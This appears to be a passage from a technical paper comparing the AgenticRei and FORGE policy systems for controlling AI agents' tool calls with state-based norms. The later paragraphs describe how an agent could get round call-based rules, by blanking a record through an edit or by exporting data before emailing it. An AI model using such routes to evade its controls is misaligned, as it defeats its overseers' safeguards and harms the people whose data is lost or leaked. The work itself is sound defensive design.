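Under default-deny, a missing permission matters more than a missing prohibition. One of Joshi and colleagues' policies forbids a payments agent from making high-value payments without treasury approval. The policy's only permission to pay also requires treasury approval, so it blocks small payments without approval too, although no prohibition covers them. The designer would have to add a permission for small payments.

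When both a permission and a prohibition apply to an action, AgenticRei follows the stated priority, while FORGE always denies the action. A FORGE designer therefore has to write each exception into the denying rule, as with "not WrittenRequest(y)" above. This makes the outcome easier to predict, but it brings back the growing list of exceptions that priorities avoid.

### The same harm by another call

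Both systems keep the basic form of the designer's rule, in which an action is forbidden when the situation meets a condition, but they drop the claim about the state the action leads to.

| | Violation atom | AgenticRei | FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for forbidding an action | the states it leads to | the agent, the action, its target and any credentials | the call's arguments, the agent's identity and earlier events |
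| Effect axioms | needed | not needed | not needed |
| Duties | follow from a ban on not acting | come with a permitted action | conditions on later calls |
| Rules for after a breach | a further norm in the violation state | alert for a missed duty | rules about later calls |

These systems are practical because they leave out the effects of actions. Nobody has to write axioms for every tool or solve the frame problem before the agent can start work. The program can decide whether to allow a tool call in milliseconds because it does not have to work out the call's effects.

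A rule about deletion covers only the calls that someone has classified as deletions, so an agent that may edit records can still overwrite one with blanks. Default-deny does not prevent this, because editing is permitted. It helps even less if the agent has a general tool that runs any database command. A harmless query and a deletion are then calls to the same tool, so the policy has to check the text of the command to tell them apart.

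FORGE works better when the harm is the spread of information. An agent forbidden to send out a customer's record might first export it to a file and then email the file. The email depends on the export, which depends on the record, so a rule about secret information still applies. The history of calls doesn't help in this way with overwriting, because whether data has been lost depends on the state of the database.

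If r means that the record still holds the customer's data, a state norm against ¬r ∧ ¬b covers deletion, overwriting and any tool the company adds later. A program can detect a violation just by checking the database after each call, but it would need to know the effects of every tool to predict one. The designer can therefore use AgenticRei or FORGE to block the known ways of violating the norm, and check the resulting state to catch the others. If the database keeps each change provisional until that check is complete, it can still undo the loss.
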